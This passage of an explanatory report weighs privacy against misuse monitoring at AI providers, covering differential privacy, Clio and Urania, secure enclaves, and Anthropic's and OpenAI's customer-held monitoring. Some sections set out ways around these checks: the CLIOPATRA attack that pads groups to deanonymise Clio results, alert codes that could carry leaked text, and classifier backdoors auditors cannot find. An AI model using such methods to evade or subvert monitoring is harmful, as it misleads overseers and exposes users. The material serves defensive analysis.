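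The distillation campaigns described earlier, which used thousands of accounts, could therefore show up clearly even under strong privacy, but the five-person fraud ring almost certainly would not. An alarm also doesn't identify the accounts that caused it. The provider could respond by tightening a filter for all its customers, but to ban the accounts responsible, it would need evidence from outside the private system.

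### The cost of counting every day

Each count a provider publishes reveals a little more about its users, and the values of ε add up. Suppose the provider wants a total ε of 1 for a month of 30 daily counts, and one user may contribute to all of them. Each count can then use an ε of only 1/30, so plain Laplace noise has a scale of 30 rather than 1. Even if honest customers never show the sign being counted, a campaign needs about 325 accounts active on the same day for an even chance of setting off that day's alarm, compared with 11 if a single count used the full ε of 1. Publishing one count at the end of the month would keep the scale at 1, but the warning might come weeks late.

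A better option is to count each account only once a month, on the first day it shows the sign. Changing one person's history then changes at most two daily counts, each by one, so noise of scale 2 is enough for all 30 days. The provider sees how many new accounts join a campaign each day, but not how many remain active. Allowing a small δ also helps because it permits Gaussian noise, which needs to grow only with the square root of the number of counts.

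Continual-release methods, which Dwork and colleagues and Hubert Chan and colleagues developed around 2010, keep a running total accurate over a long period. They publish noisy totals for blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more days, because adding up noisy daily counts would also add up their noise. The total for 13 days then needs only three numbers, from an eight-day, a four-day and a one-day block. Each day falls into one block of each size, so a person's contribution affects few of the published numbers.

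Whether blocks reduce the error depends on how many counts there are. If each account counts once, the typical error in a 30-day total is about 15 accounts when the provider adds the daily counts, but can reach 28 with blocks. For hourly counts over a year, adding them all gives an error of about 265, and blocks reduce it to 143 or less.

A system that runs indefinitely would eventually use up any fixed ε. It can instead limit ε over any 30 consecutive days, so that activity in January stops counting against the limit by March. This sliding window also lets the system save its allowance for days when something changes. The system checks privately whether today's count differs much from the last published one, and if not, it republishes the old number. If these checks use half the allowance and only three counts in any 30 days need updating, each update has noise of scale 6 rather than 30.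 The checks are also noisy, however, so a small campaign may not trigger an update. And because the limit covers only 30 days at a time, a customer who uses the model all year can accumulate an ε of about 12.

### If someone seizes the memory

Adding noise to published counts doesn't protect the data the system stores to produce them. A program that counts each account once has to store a list of the accounts it has already counted, and a thief or court could obtain that list. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) notes that the problem is simple if the system can keep its memory hidden, since it can then store exact data and add noise only when it publishes.

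Pan-privacy is for systems that can't rely on this. It requires that someone who sees the memory at any one moment, along with the final output, still learns very little about any single item, according to *Pan-Private Uniformity Testing* (2019). A stricter version protects everything one user does. The following method, adapted from the work by Dwork and colleagues that introduced the idea, provides that protection at ε = 1:

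1. The system stores one bit for each account and sets it at first by tossing a fair coin.
2. Each time an account shows the warning sign, the system replaces its bit with the result of a biased coin, which gives a 1 three-quarters of the time.
3. At the end, the system counts the 1s, subtracts half the number of accounts and divides by 0.25. This estimates how many accounts ever showed the sign. It then adds Laplace noise before publishing the estimate.

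A thief who finds a 1 next to an account learns little, because half of all innocent accounts have one too. An account that shows the sign a hundred times has the same odds of having a 1 as an account that shows it once. By contrast, a thief who stole the running totals described earlier could see which accounts looked most suspicious.

The protection makes the counts far less accurate. With a million accounts, the random bits alone produce a typical error of about 2,000. Alibaba's alleged 25,000 accounts would stand out, but Moonshot's 5,380 could be mistaken for chance in a system that checks every day.

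Pan-privacy also has to be part of the design from the start. *Improved Pan-Private Stream Density Estimation* (2021) points out that ordinary low-memory methods for summarising a data stream don't provide it. *Pan-private Algorithms* (2010) considers an intrusion that comes without warning, so the system can't erase anything first. The basic guarantee covers only one intrusion, so someone who copies the memory just before and just after a request may see the account's bit change. Chan and colleagues defined pan-privacy for systems that publish results continually. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) extends their definition to attackers who adapt what they send to the results they have already seen, but still covers only a single intrusion.

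### Counting without a trusted collector

In the methods described so far, the provider reads every request and adds the noise itself. Other methods produce counts when the text stays on users' devices, or when several companies each hold part of it.

The statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. Each device gives the true answer with some probability and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 1, the answer is true 73% of the time, so nobody can be sure whether any single answer is true. BinaryShield's random bit flips work in the same way. If none of a million devices has seen the sign, about 269,000 will report it anyway, and the collector corrects for this. The corrected total has a typical error of about 960 devices, compared with about 1.4 when a trusted collector adds Laplace noise to the true count.

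Prio, which Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh introduced in 2017, avoids most of this error by splitting each answer between two or more servers:

1. A device that has seen the sign has the value 1, and any other device has the value 0. To send a 1, it might send 637 to one server and 364 to another. The first number is random, and the two add up to 1 modulo 1,000. (Real systems use a much larger modulus.)
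2. The device also sends a proof that the hidden value is 0 or 1, so it can't add 500 to the count.
3. Each server adds up the numbers it received. Combining the servers' totals gives the exact count.

No server can learn an individual answer unless the servers collude. Exact counts can still expose people, so the servers must also add noise to provide differential privacy. Several AI providers could use a version of this method to learn how many accounts in total had used a scam template, without any of them disclosing its own count.

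Prio suits questions the collector knows in advance. STAR, which researchers connected with the browser company Brave published in 2022, can find popular values that nobody has listed, such as a new jailbreak prompt. Each device encrypts its value with a key derived from the value itself and attaches one share of that key. As in Apple's photo plan, the collector can decrypt a value only once it has enough shares, here from different devices that sent the same value. A separate server helps derive the keys so the collector can't test guesses on its own. STAR takes little computation but doesn't provide differential privacy. If decryption requires 100 shares, someone who submits 99 copies of a value can learn whether at least one other device sent it.

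None of these methods can ensure that a suspect's device sends correct answers. Prio's proof shows only that each answer is a 0 or 1.

### Protecting only people who are not targets

The limit on flagging individuals doesn't apply if the privacy guarantee excludes the people a provider wants to find. *Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns et al., 2015) divides a population into "protected" people, whose data must have little effect on the results, and "targeted" people, who have no such protection.

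Private search algorithms can look for targets in a social network, starting from people already known to be targets. The algorithms rank everyone else by closeness to that group, for example by the number of short paths connecting them to it, and add noise to the ranking. An investigator then checks the highest-ranked person. If that person is a target, they join the group and the search continues. An observer who sees the list of targets learns very little about the connections of any protected person. On real social network data, the private search found almost as many targets as a search without privacy.

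An AI provider could start with one confirmed fraud account and rank others by shared payment cards, shared networks and similar requests. But the method needs a reliable way to check each candidate, which would probably mean reading the person's conversations. The investigator would then see what innocent candidates had written, even if nobody else did. An innocent person whom the investigator wrongly labels a target also loses the method's privacy protection.

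Kearns and colleagues exclude some common search methods because these methods conflict with the privacy of protected people. For example, a search that finds a second target only through an innocent person who knows both targets would reveal that person's connections. Fraud investigators often rely on this kind of link.

### Clio and minimum group sizes

Anthropic's main system for studying how people use its models relies on summaries and minimum group sizes instead of mathematical noise. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described how the original version worked:

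1. A small model summarised each conversation, with instructions to leave out names and other private details.
2. Software turned the summaries into embeddings and grouped similar ones.
3. It dropped any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model read a sample of summaries from each remaining group and wrote a title and description.
5. A model checked the descriptions and removed any group whose description still contained private information.

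Staff could then browse the groups on a map, from broad subjects down to narrow ones. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

In a privacy test of Clio on 5,000 conversations, an AI model flagged about 10% of the originals as containing private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. That model had correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test examples. To test accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 conversations on 20 known subjects, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the right subject. It assigned 84% correctly in a similar set about harmful subjects.

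Clio also found coordinated abuse in real traffic. Many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic, though no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Another group of accounts used the same complex prompt structure to produce sexually explicit role-play, and several others were reselling access to Claude. Because Clio groups requests by meaning, it caught some that simple text matching would have missed.

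However, Anthropic found this abuse with several of Clio's privacy protections switched off. Its safety investigations don't use the minimum group sizes or the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can link the results to accounts and read flagged conversations. The cases are good evidence that grouping requests by meaning helps detect abuse, but not that the privacy-protecting version would have caught the same campaigns.

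Even the safety version of Clio depends on finding a pattern across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. They also keep the number of groups secret, because knowing it would help attackers estimate how large a campaign could grow before Clio gave it its own group.

Clio also showed that Anthropic's safety classifiers often wrongly flagged people who wanted help with CVs and job applications. A provider looking for fraudulent cover letters would face the same problem, and aggregate counts can reveal it without identifying any applicant.

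Anthropic has also used Clio, which it later renamed Anthropic Insights, in misuse investigations, together with classifiers and a method that summarises conversations in stages. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the tool on 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.002% broke its election rules, which would be about five conversations. That figure helps judge how common such misuse is, but it is too small to show whether any of it was coordinated.

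The version with minimum group sizes can also alert safety staff. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), three outside research groups used the system to study samples of roughly 250,000 conversations each. When a study finds a category of rule-breaking, the company gives the aggregated results to its safety team.

### Why a minimum group size is not a guarantee

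A minimum group size doesn't limit what someone can infer by combining results. In an example from Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), a report on 100 conversations puts 70% in the "low frustration" category and 29% in "medium". The one remaining conversation must be "high", even if the system withholds that category for being too small. Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it leads to a fact about an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

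An attacker can also fill a group with their own conversations. If a group needs 50 members and the attacker supplies 49, the group can meet the minimum with only one other person in it. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested this attack on a local copy of Clio, using invented medical conversations as targets. The attack sometimes recovered the target's illness, and Clio's AI privacy check missed the leaks. The attack reached a smaller share of targets when Clio analysed more conversations.

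Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because an outsider doesn't know which weeks a study will cover, and the planted conversations would have to be randomly sampled and then pass human review. It also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the outside researchers' results. The specialists couldn't identify any users, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't rule out their attack, because giving outsiders access creates new motives for planting conversations.

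Higher minimums make these attacks harder, but they also hide larger campaigns. Differential privacy would limit the effect of the fiftieth person's data even if an attacker controlled the other 49.

### Urania's formal guarantee

Google researchers set out to build a system like Clio with that stronger protection. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, changed the process so that noise enters before anyone sees a result:

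1. A model summarises each conversation, and software turns the summary into an embedding.
2. A differentially private algorithm chooses the centres of the groups, and each conversation joins the nearest one.
3. Software adds noise to the size of each group and drops those that fall below a threshold.
4. A model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200 for each of a sample of conversations. Software adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common ones.
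5. A model writes a description of each group from those keywords alone.

The last model receives no conversations, so the guarantee doesn't depend on whether that model follows instructions to leave out private details. The system's total ε is the sum of the values for its separate steps.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured how many topics it preserved out of those found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio. The ε totals below include 1 for group sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

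| Total ε | Topics preserved |
|---|---|
| No privacy noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

At the strongest privacy setting, the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. The descriptions also became vaguer. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the non-private system filed the request under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A list of 200 common keywords is unlikely to include the detail that would identify a new campaign.

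AI judges nevertheless preferred Urania's descriptions to the non-private ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons. But when a judge scored each description separately, both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5, so the preference means little.

To test privacy, the researchers generated small sets of conversations, half of which included one about a sensitive medical subject, and tried to tell from the output whether it was there. The AUC was 0.53 for Urania and 0.58 for the non-private version, where 0.5 is guesswork. The attack was simple and barely worked on either system, so the test is little evidence of how Urania would withstand a better one. Urania's ε in this test was 21, so in theory one conversation could make an output more than a billion times as likely. Annamalai and colleagues, one of whom also worked on Urania, tried their own attack on a version of it. At an ε of 25, the attack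 was much less reliable than it was against Clio, but at 50 it still sometimes succeeded.

Urania's guarantee covers each conversation separately, so someone with ten conversations in the data could have a total ε ten times as large. Liu and colleagues leave protection for whole users, and for data that keeps arriving, to future research. They mention finding safety policy violations as a reason to study chatbot use, but they didn't test whether Urania could find any.

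*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes Google's later use of Urania to study image generation and editing. *SHIP* (2026), which describes a newer differentially private system, notes that most earlier methods for discovering categories count each attribute separately. Such counts might show a rise in cover letters and a rise in new accounts, but not that the new accounts were writing the cover letters.

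## Can a secure enclave analyse text that nobody can read?

A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated environment whose contents the company running the computer can't read, as long as the hardware works as its makers intend. A program inside the enclave can analyse a month of someone's requests together. It can flag a single account, which differential privacy rules out, and it works from the original words, which a score ledger doesn't keep. However, the text still exists in encrypted form, and users' privacy depends on what the program's alerts reveal and who can change the program.

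### From request to alert

A provider that wants to read 30 days of requests together could combine the usual parts as follows:

1. The provider writes a monitoring program and puts its fingerprint, a hash of the exact software, in a public log.
2. When the program starts in an enclave, it generates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt text with the public key, but only the program can decrypt it.
3. The customer's software checks which program holds the private key, then encrypts each request.
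4. A model in a similar enclave answers the request. The provider's disks store the request and response in encrypted form, with a new storage key each day.
5. Every night, the monitoring program decrypts each account's last 30 days inside the enclave and reads them together.
6. If it finds misuse, it sends out an account number, a category and a severity, and nothing else.
7. When a day's text is 30 days old, the program destroys that day's key, which makes every remaining copy unreadable, including those in backups.

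This program would have access to the full text of the fraud ring's cover letters and its invoice template. It could run the clustering monitor that Brown and colleagues built. Investigators could also search older text for a newly discovered warning sign, which a running total doesn't allow. The main drawback is the amount of computing required, because a monitor that rereads a 30-day window every night reads each request 30 times. Keeping summaries inside the enclave could reduce this.

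The design limits who can read raw traffic, but the provider still stores it. A court could order the provider to preserve the encrypted text and, if the provider can change the program, to stop destroying the keys. A thief could copy the encrypted text and look for a flaw that exposes the keys within 30 days.

### How a customer can tell which program is running

In remote attestation, the hardware provides signed evidence of which program an enclave is running. The customer's software first sends a random number so that an old response can't be reused. The processor hashes the program, then signs the hash, the random number and the program's public key together, using a signing key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The customer's software checks the signature and looks for the hash in the public log.

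Nobody can tell from a hash what a program does, so somebody has to connect the hash to source code that people can read. This requires a reproducible build, where anyone who compiles the same source code gets the same file and therefore the same hash. Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that public logs also keep old attestations and code changes, so auditors can check later what ran on a given day. A public log also makes it hard to give one customer a special program that copies their text, because that program's hash would have to appear in the log too.

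Attestation can also control which enclaves receive a key. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a system that releases a model's decryption key to an enclave only after verifying what the enclave is running. A monitor could receive each day's storage key in the same way. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* covers protecting both users' data and the model. The hardware that protects users' data also makes models harder to steal, so AI companies have a reason to build enclaves even if customers never ask for them.

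Early enclaves covered only a computer's main processor and its memory, but large models run on graphics processors (GPUs). Newer GPUs have their own protected mode and sign a separate attestation. Google Cloud describes a service that encrypts data as it travels between the main processor and the GPU. The customer's software has to check both attestations, because a genuine enclave could still pass text to an unprotected GPU, where it could be read.

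*OpenPcc* (2026) presents a prototype that combines the two attestations with tamper-proof software logs. The prototype ran a small language model, Llama-3 8B, on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. For each request, the added checks took a single-digit percentage of the time the GPU spent running the model. This excludes the slowdown from the protected hardware itself, but suggests that speed is no longer the main obstacle.

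### Private AI services from Apple, WhatsApp and Google

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI tasks too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers whose software appears in a public log can decrypt it. Another company's relay hides the phone's network address, and a blind-signature token shows that the request comes from a valid device without showing which one. The server deletes the request after answering it, and Apple's staff cannot log in to a running server.

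WhatsApp's Private Processing (2025) does similar work for features such as message summaries, using AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Google's Private AI Compute (2025) uses Google's own AI chips.

According to their published designs, none of these services looks for misuse across requests. All three are built to discard each request once they have answered it. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, runs a model in an enclave to check whether summaries meet Meta's standards, but the model checks one request at a time. Apple's system can pass eight bits of fraud information, enough to distinguish 256 cases, when a phone collects its tokens. Apple hasn't explained what the bits mean.

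These services show that attestation, public logs and protected AI chips can work in products for ordinary users, but not that an enclave can safely store a month of text. They protect privacy largely by deleting requests and hiding who sent them. A post published by the Cloud Security Alliance makes both practices principles of a proposed standard called OpenPCC (separate from the similarly named prototype), under which providers must not store prompts at all and users must remain anonymous. A monitor that detects misuse across many requests conflicts with both principles because it has to store information from earlier requests and link related ones.

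Apple's relay and tokens prevent an intruder who controls one server from steering a chosen person's requests to it. A monitor that links requests also loses this defence, because it has to gather a whole month of each customer's requests in one place. The provider could divide its customers among 1,000 machines with separate keys, so that a break-in at one machine exposes only 0.1% of them. But if the five members of the fraud ring were on five different machines, no machine could compare their cover letters.

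### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI is testing enclaves for business customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman announced the pilot, called Private Inference, on November 25, 2026. The service keeps prompts and responses encrypted except inside attested hardware, where the model processes them. The alpha has a small group of customers and no date for general release. *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), adds that OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design, the customers' names or the price, and that the project's leader said the company was acquiring more confidential-computing capacity.

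Private Inference protects text while a model processes it, which could stop thefts like the one in October, when an intruder copied requests as they arrived. A companion system, which OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing, monitors for misuse across requests.

In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk at a 2026 USENIX conference, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team building this kind of infrastructure, argues that encryption, enclaves and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access to users' data. He rejects the assumption that safety requires broad access to that data and that privacy means giving up safeguards. He also argues that outsiders can audit the guarantees these technologies provide more easily than a company's policy.

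Whether a sealed monitor improves both safety and privacy depends on what the provider does now. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider monitors only single requests, so a sealed monitor would catch more misuse, but it would store text that nobody stores today. If the provider now keeps readable text for 30 days, a sealed monitor would be more private, but investigators would lose the context they get from reading conversations. Safety and privacy would both improve only in this second case, and only if the sealed monitor were at least as good as the one it replaced. No provider appears to have published a test of that.

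Tetali also lists difficulties with trust boundaries, operational trade-offs, appeals, incidents and software updates. Appeals are hard because the reviewer may not be able to see the conversation. Incidents are hard because engineers usually fix a broken system by looking at the data that broke it. If they build a way around the enclave for emergencies, an intruder may find it.

### Attacks on the hardware

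In 2025, several academic teams broke the leading enclaves by attaching cheap equipment between a server's processor and its memory. One setup cost less than $1,000 and worked against enclaves on recent Intel and AMD processors. It also undermined NVIDIA's protection for GPUs, which relies on those processors. The researchers could extract secrets, including keys used to sign attestations. Someone with such a key could convince a remote customer that an ordinary computer, on which they can read everything, is a genuine enclave.

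Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves were never meant to resist someone with physical access to the machine, and NVIDIA also excludes sophisticated physical attacks. This is a reasonable answer for a customer worried about remote attackers, but a poor one if the worry is the provider itself or a government that can send officers into the building.

A software update can't replace the memory encryption in chips that companies have already bought, so most of the response has focused on physical access to the chips rather than on making them harder to break. Some smaller providers support a public register called Proof of Cloud, which links individual machines to known data centres. Apple already scanned its servers' circuit boards with X-rays during manufacture and inspected samples after installation. An AI provider could also rent enclaves in another company's building, so that reading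 the text would require both companies to cooperate.

### Attacks on the software

The break-ins of November 2026 didn't require physical access to a machine. Miller describes two of them, both at companies that sell enclave-based AI services. One was Phala, apparently among the three providers that OpenRouter dropped after the Dragos study. Phala's breached server was running in a mode that lets developers bypass the enclave's protection, and the intruder got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave. A software developer had already reported similar problems there. Miller argues that the enclave should have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly.

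At the other company, NEAR AI, the flaw was in software inside the enclave. A program that serves models had a control function for updating them, which could turn incoming data into running code. The function was supposed to require an administrator's password, but NEAR AI had never set one. A second flaw, in the company's own software, let outside requests reach a control function. Between November 6 and 8, an attacker used both flaws to run malicious code.

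Attestation can't prevent this kind of attack, because it proves which program started, not that the program is free of mistakes or that nobody has since taken control of it. An attack would also do more harm to a monitor with memory. An intruder in NEAR AI's server might have seen the requests that passed through during those days, but one in a 30-day monitor could also read those from the previous month.

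Outside review nearly prevented the NEAR AI attack. Teemoon, a company that makes an app for the service, had reviewed dozens of versions of NEAR AI's software. In August it pointed out that the control functions had no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's own software separated them from the internet. But it missed the function that could run code and the flaw that let the attacker reach that function.

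Miller found only one professional audit of the software behind these services, from 2025, and no provider that rewards people for reporting flaws. Volunteers do most of the checking, and four of their reviews, including one by Miller, missed a weakness at Venice, a company that resells such services. The key for encrypting the model's answer travelled outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's server rewrote it every time. A dishonest employee could have substituted another key and read the answers.

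Even the better audits that large companies can afford find serious problems. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed WhatsApp's Private Processing and found that outsiders couldn't reproduce its builds, so nobody could confirm that the running software matched the source code they had examined. Meta has since made some progress on this. It also fixed another flaw from the review, which would have let an attacker reuse an old attestation indefinitely.

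### What an alert can reveal

Even a perfect enclave has to send out alerts, and whoever receives them learns something about the text. Suppose each alert gives one of eight categories and one of four severity levels. There are 32 combinations, so each alert can carry 5 bits of information. A program designed to leak text could use these combinations as a code. A 16-digit number, such as a payment card's, contains about 53 bits, so a program that sent one alert a day could leak it in 11 days while every alert looked normal.

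Limiting the program to at most one alert per account in 30 days would slow this down. There would be 30 × 32 + 1 = 961 possible outcomes, counting the day of the alert and the possibility of no alert. That is about 10 bits a month, so leaking the card number would take six months. But the limit would also block a second, more urgent warning about the same account. The enclave would also need a reliable count of the alerts it has sent, because an operator who controls the disks could reset the count by restoring an old copy of the records.

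Limiting the number of output bits doesn't limit what they can reveal. A newspaper's source might be the only one of a million customers who has asked how to send documents to a journalist anonymously. A program that looked for this question would need just one bit per account to identify that person, and it could still label the alert "fraud".

The enclave can also leak information without sending an alert. If the program fetches older text only for accounts that already look suspicious, the operator can tell from the disk activity which accounts those are. The program can avoid this by reading the same amount for every account, but it then has to read more data.

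If the monitor combines several people's requests, outsiders may also learn what others are asking about. Suppose it refuses a request when the matching cluster already contains five suspicious texts. A competitor could send five texts about an unannounced chemical process. If the monitor refuses the fifth, the competitor learns that somebody else has been asking about the same process, because only four of the texts already in the cluster were the competitor's own. Making refusals independent of other people's text would prevent this, but the monitor could then only alert staff to a campaign, not stop it immediately.

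### Who can change the program

A provider must update its monitor to fix flaws and recognise new kinds of misuse. Each update has a new fingerprint, so someone must decide whether the new program may have the keys to text that customers sent under the old one. If the provider can decide alone, it can approve a program that copies out every conversation. The public log would record the change, but customers might not notice until after the program had run.

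It would help to have every update take effect 30 days after its fingerprint appeared in the log. By then, the program would have destroyed the keys to all text received before the fingerprint appeared, and customers who objected could leave before the new program read any of their text. But the provider couldn't search that older text for new warning signs or repair an urgent flaw quickly. An outside auditor could approve urgent updates without the delay, though customers would then have to trust the auditor.

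The fingerprint must also cover everything that affects the program's behaviour. If the monitor is a language model, changing one sentence of its instructions from "look for planned violence" to "look for planned protests" changes what it searches for, but a fingerprint of the software alone would stay the same.

Publishing all of this would let customers check it, but it would also help criminals. As with Apple's NeuralHash, anyone with a copy of the detector can practise evading it in private. Most AI providers would therefore want to keep at least part of the monitor secret.

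One compromise is to put the secret classifier inside a public program. The public part would have no internet access. It would pass the text to the classifier and release only permitted alerts, up to the limit. Customers could then verify how much information can leave, whatever the classifier does, but would have to trust someone else about what it looks for. The provider could also log the classifier's fingerprint immediately and publish the classifier a year later, when criminals would gain less from it. Anyone could then check whether it had searched for something it shouldn't have.

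Auditors could examine the secret part in confidence, but testing a neural network can miss a hidden trigger. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can plant a trigger that no practical amount of testing will find. An auditor can run thousands of political texts through the classifier and confirm that it flags none of them, but can't rule out a secret phrase that makes it flag anyone who uses it.

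Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, intends to release all the software that serves its models in enclaves. Independent auditors could then confirm that the software doesn't record or export customers' data. Publishing the software is harder for a monitor than for a service that only answers requests, because a company has more reason to hide how it detects misuse than how it runs a model.

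### Encrypted analysis without trusted hardware

Homomorphic encryption, the technique SealCall uses to check an AI agent's actions, needs no enclave. In one older version, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their sum, and raising an encrypted number to a power multiplies the number inside. A provider with weights 3 and 5 can therefore score two encrypted features of a request, *x* and *y*:

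Enc(*x*)³ × Enc(*y*)⁵ = Enc(3*x* + 5*y*)

If *x* is 1 and *y* is 2, the result is an encrypted 13. The provider has computed the score without learning the features or the result, but someone still has to decrypt it. If the customer holds the key, a criminal can lie about the score, and if the provider holds it, the provider can decrypt the request as well. The usual solution is to split the key among several organisations, which have to cooperate to decrypt anything and should agree to decrypt only scores.

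Secure multi-party computation splits the text instead of the key. Two or three organisations each receive a share of every number that encodes the text, as in Prio. Each organisation can add its shares alone, but multiplying two hidden numbers usually requires the organisations to exchange messages, and a language model does billions of multiplications. Customers have to trust the organisations not to collude, instead of trusting a chip manufacturer.

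The computing time depends on how complex the classifier is. Comparing lists of numbers, as SealCall does, is already practical, but running even a small language model takes far longer.

| System | Method | Task | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SealCall (2026) | Homomorphic encryption | Comparing an action with unsafe examples | 0.18 seconds |
| NEXUS (2024) | Homomorphic encryption on GPUs | Running BERT, a small language model from 2018, on a short text | 37 seconds and 164 megabytes of data |
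| PUMA (2023) | Multi-party computation | Producing one token with LLaMA-7B | About 5 minutes |

Without encryption, a GPU can run BERT on a short text in a few milliseconds. At 37 seconds per request, checking a million requests a day would take about 430 copies of the NEXUS hardware running constantly, and each request would still be judged on its own. Researchers have since made these methods faster, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic considered homomorphic encryption too immature to run AI models. Homomorphic encryption could already work for computing a simple score or comparing embeddings across accounts. A capable model still needs an enclave to read a month of someone's conversations.

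## How do the systems offered by AI companies work?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both built monitors that read a business customer's requests together without showing the text to the provider's staff. Both let the customer store the text for about 30 days. They differ in how much text they store and who receives the alerts. Neither company's announcement says how much misuse its monitor catches.

### From Anthropic's 30-day rule to customer-held storage

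On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts to its most capable models, and the models' responses, for 30 days. By late November, its *Covered Models* listed six models under this rule, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

The rule changed little for individual subscribers, whose text Anthropic already kept. But organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) had to turn on retention in a workspace (a separate area for one team or project) before using the new models there. Anthropic left ZDR in place in their other workspaces. By default, no employee can open the stored text, and any access is recorded in a log that reviewers can't alter.

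Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on these terms, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed the puzzles. In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that customers accustomed to ZDR would dislike the rule, and that the company could lose business if its rivals didn't adopt it too.

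On August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's data-logging requirement. The next day, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic planned to soften that requirement. On September 1, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a system that would let customers hold the text themselves. Anthropic says it designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the hundred largest American companies.

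OpenAI began a phased rollout of PSP on September 22, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyer's guide from the consultancy Convective. EFS entered public beta in late November, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*.

The title of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* is therefore misleading. Thirty-day storage was still the default in late November, and under EFS the text is still stored, but in a different place. Anthropic has dropped the requirement only for eligible organisations, which can use the three Fable models with ZDR for their own internal business applications until EFS is ready for them.

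This temporary exemption is in tension with Anthropic's argument that it needs stored text. For nearly three months, the company accepted weaker monitoring of some customers' use of its most capable public models. It may have judged that a bank whose own staff use the model poses little risk. But Anthropic also cites stolen business credentials as a reason for storing text, and a thief can steal a bank's credentials too.

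### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards work

With all of its privacy options switched on, EFS works as follows:

1. The customer sends a request to Claude, and Anthropic's usual classifiers check it on its own.
2. The prompt and response go to storage in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's key. Anthropic and the cloud company keep no copy after the transfer.
3. Automated systems read a rolling window of this stored text. They look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, for signs of stolen credentials, and for AI agents exceeding what their users intended.
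4. If they find a worrying pattern, they create an alert called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses.
5. The customer's security staff collect the alert and decide what to do.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, adds that customers can feed Safety Cases into the software they already use to track security alerts. Customers have the original conversations, so they can compare each alert with them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers also have to find the staff to do this.

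Customer-held storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a company that wants to keep Anthropic's staff from seeing its conversations should check that it has chosen automated review, not just customer-held storage. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer's cloud provider charges for storage and for each read by the monitor.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the length of the rolling window, though *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that the 30-day requirement still applies. If so, the monitor has as much text to work with under EFS as it does when Anthropic stores the data itself. It could then search old requests for a newly discovered warning sign, as long as it can still use the customer's key.

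Anthropic loses the chance to learn from reading users' text. Pogorelec reports that nobody at Anthropic or the cloud company can review the text, and that Anthropic doesn't use it to train models or classifiers. When EFS wrongly flags a toxicologist, Anthropic can correct the classifier only if the customer reports the mistake. Its investigators also can't spot the kind of harmless-looking detail, such as a work report, that has exposed covert operations in the past.

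The announcement is also vague about enforcement. Flags go straight to the customer, whose "people take it from there". That works if the culprit is a rogue employee or someone with a stolen key, but if the company itself is the culprit, the flag would warn it. Anthropic can still block individual requests with its usual classifiers. It is unclear from the announcement whether Anthropic also receives a record of each Safety Case, or what Anthropic would do if a customer ignored one.

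### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI's system also puts text in the customer's storage, but not all of it. Convective describes the process from OpenAI's implementation guide, and OpenAI describes the alerts in its August announcement:

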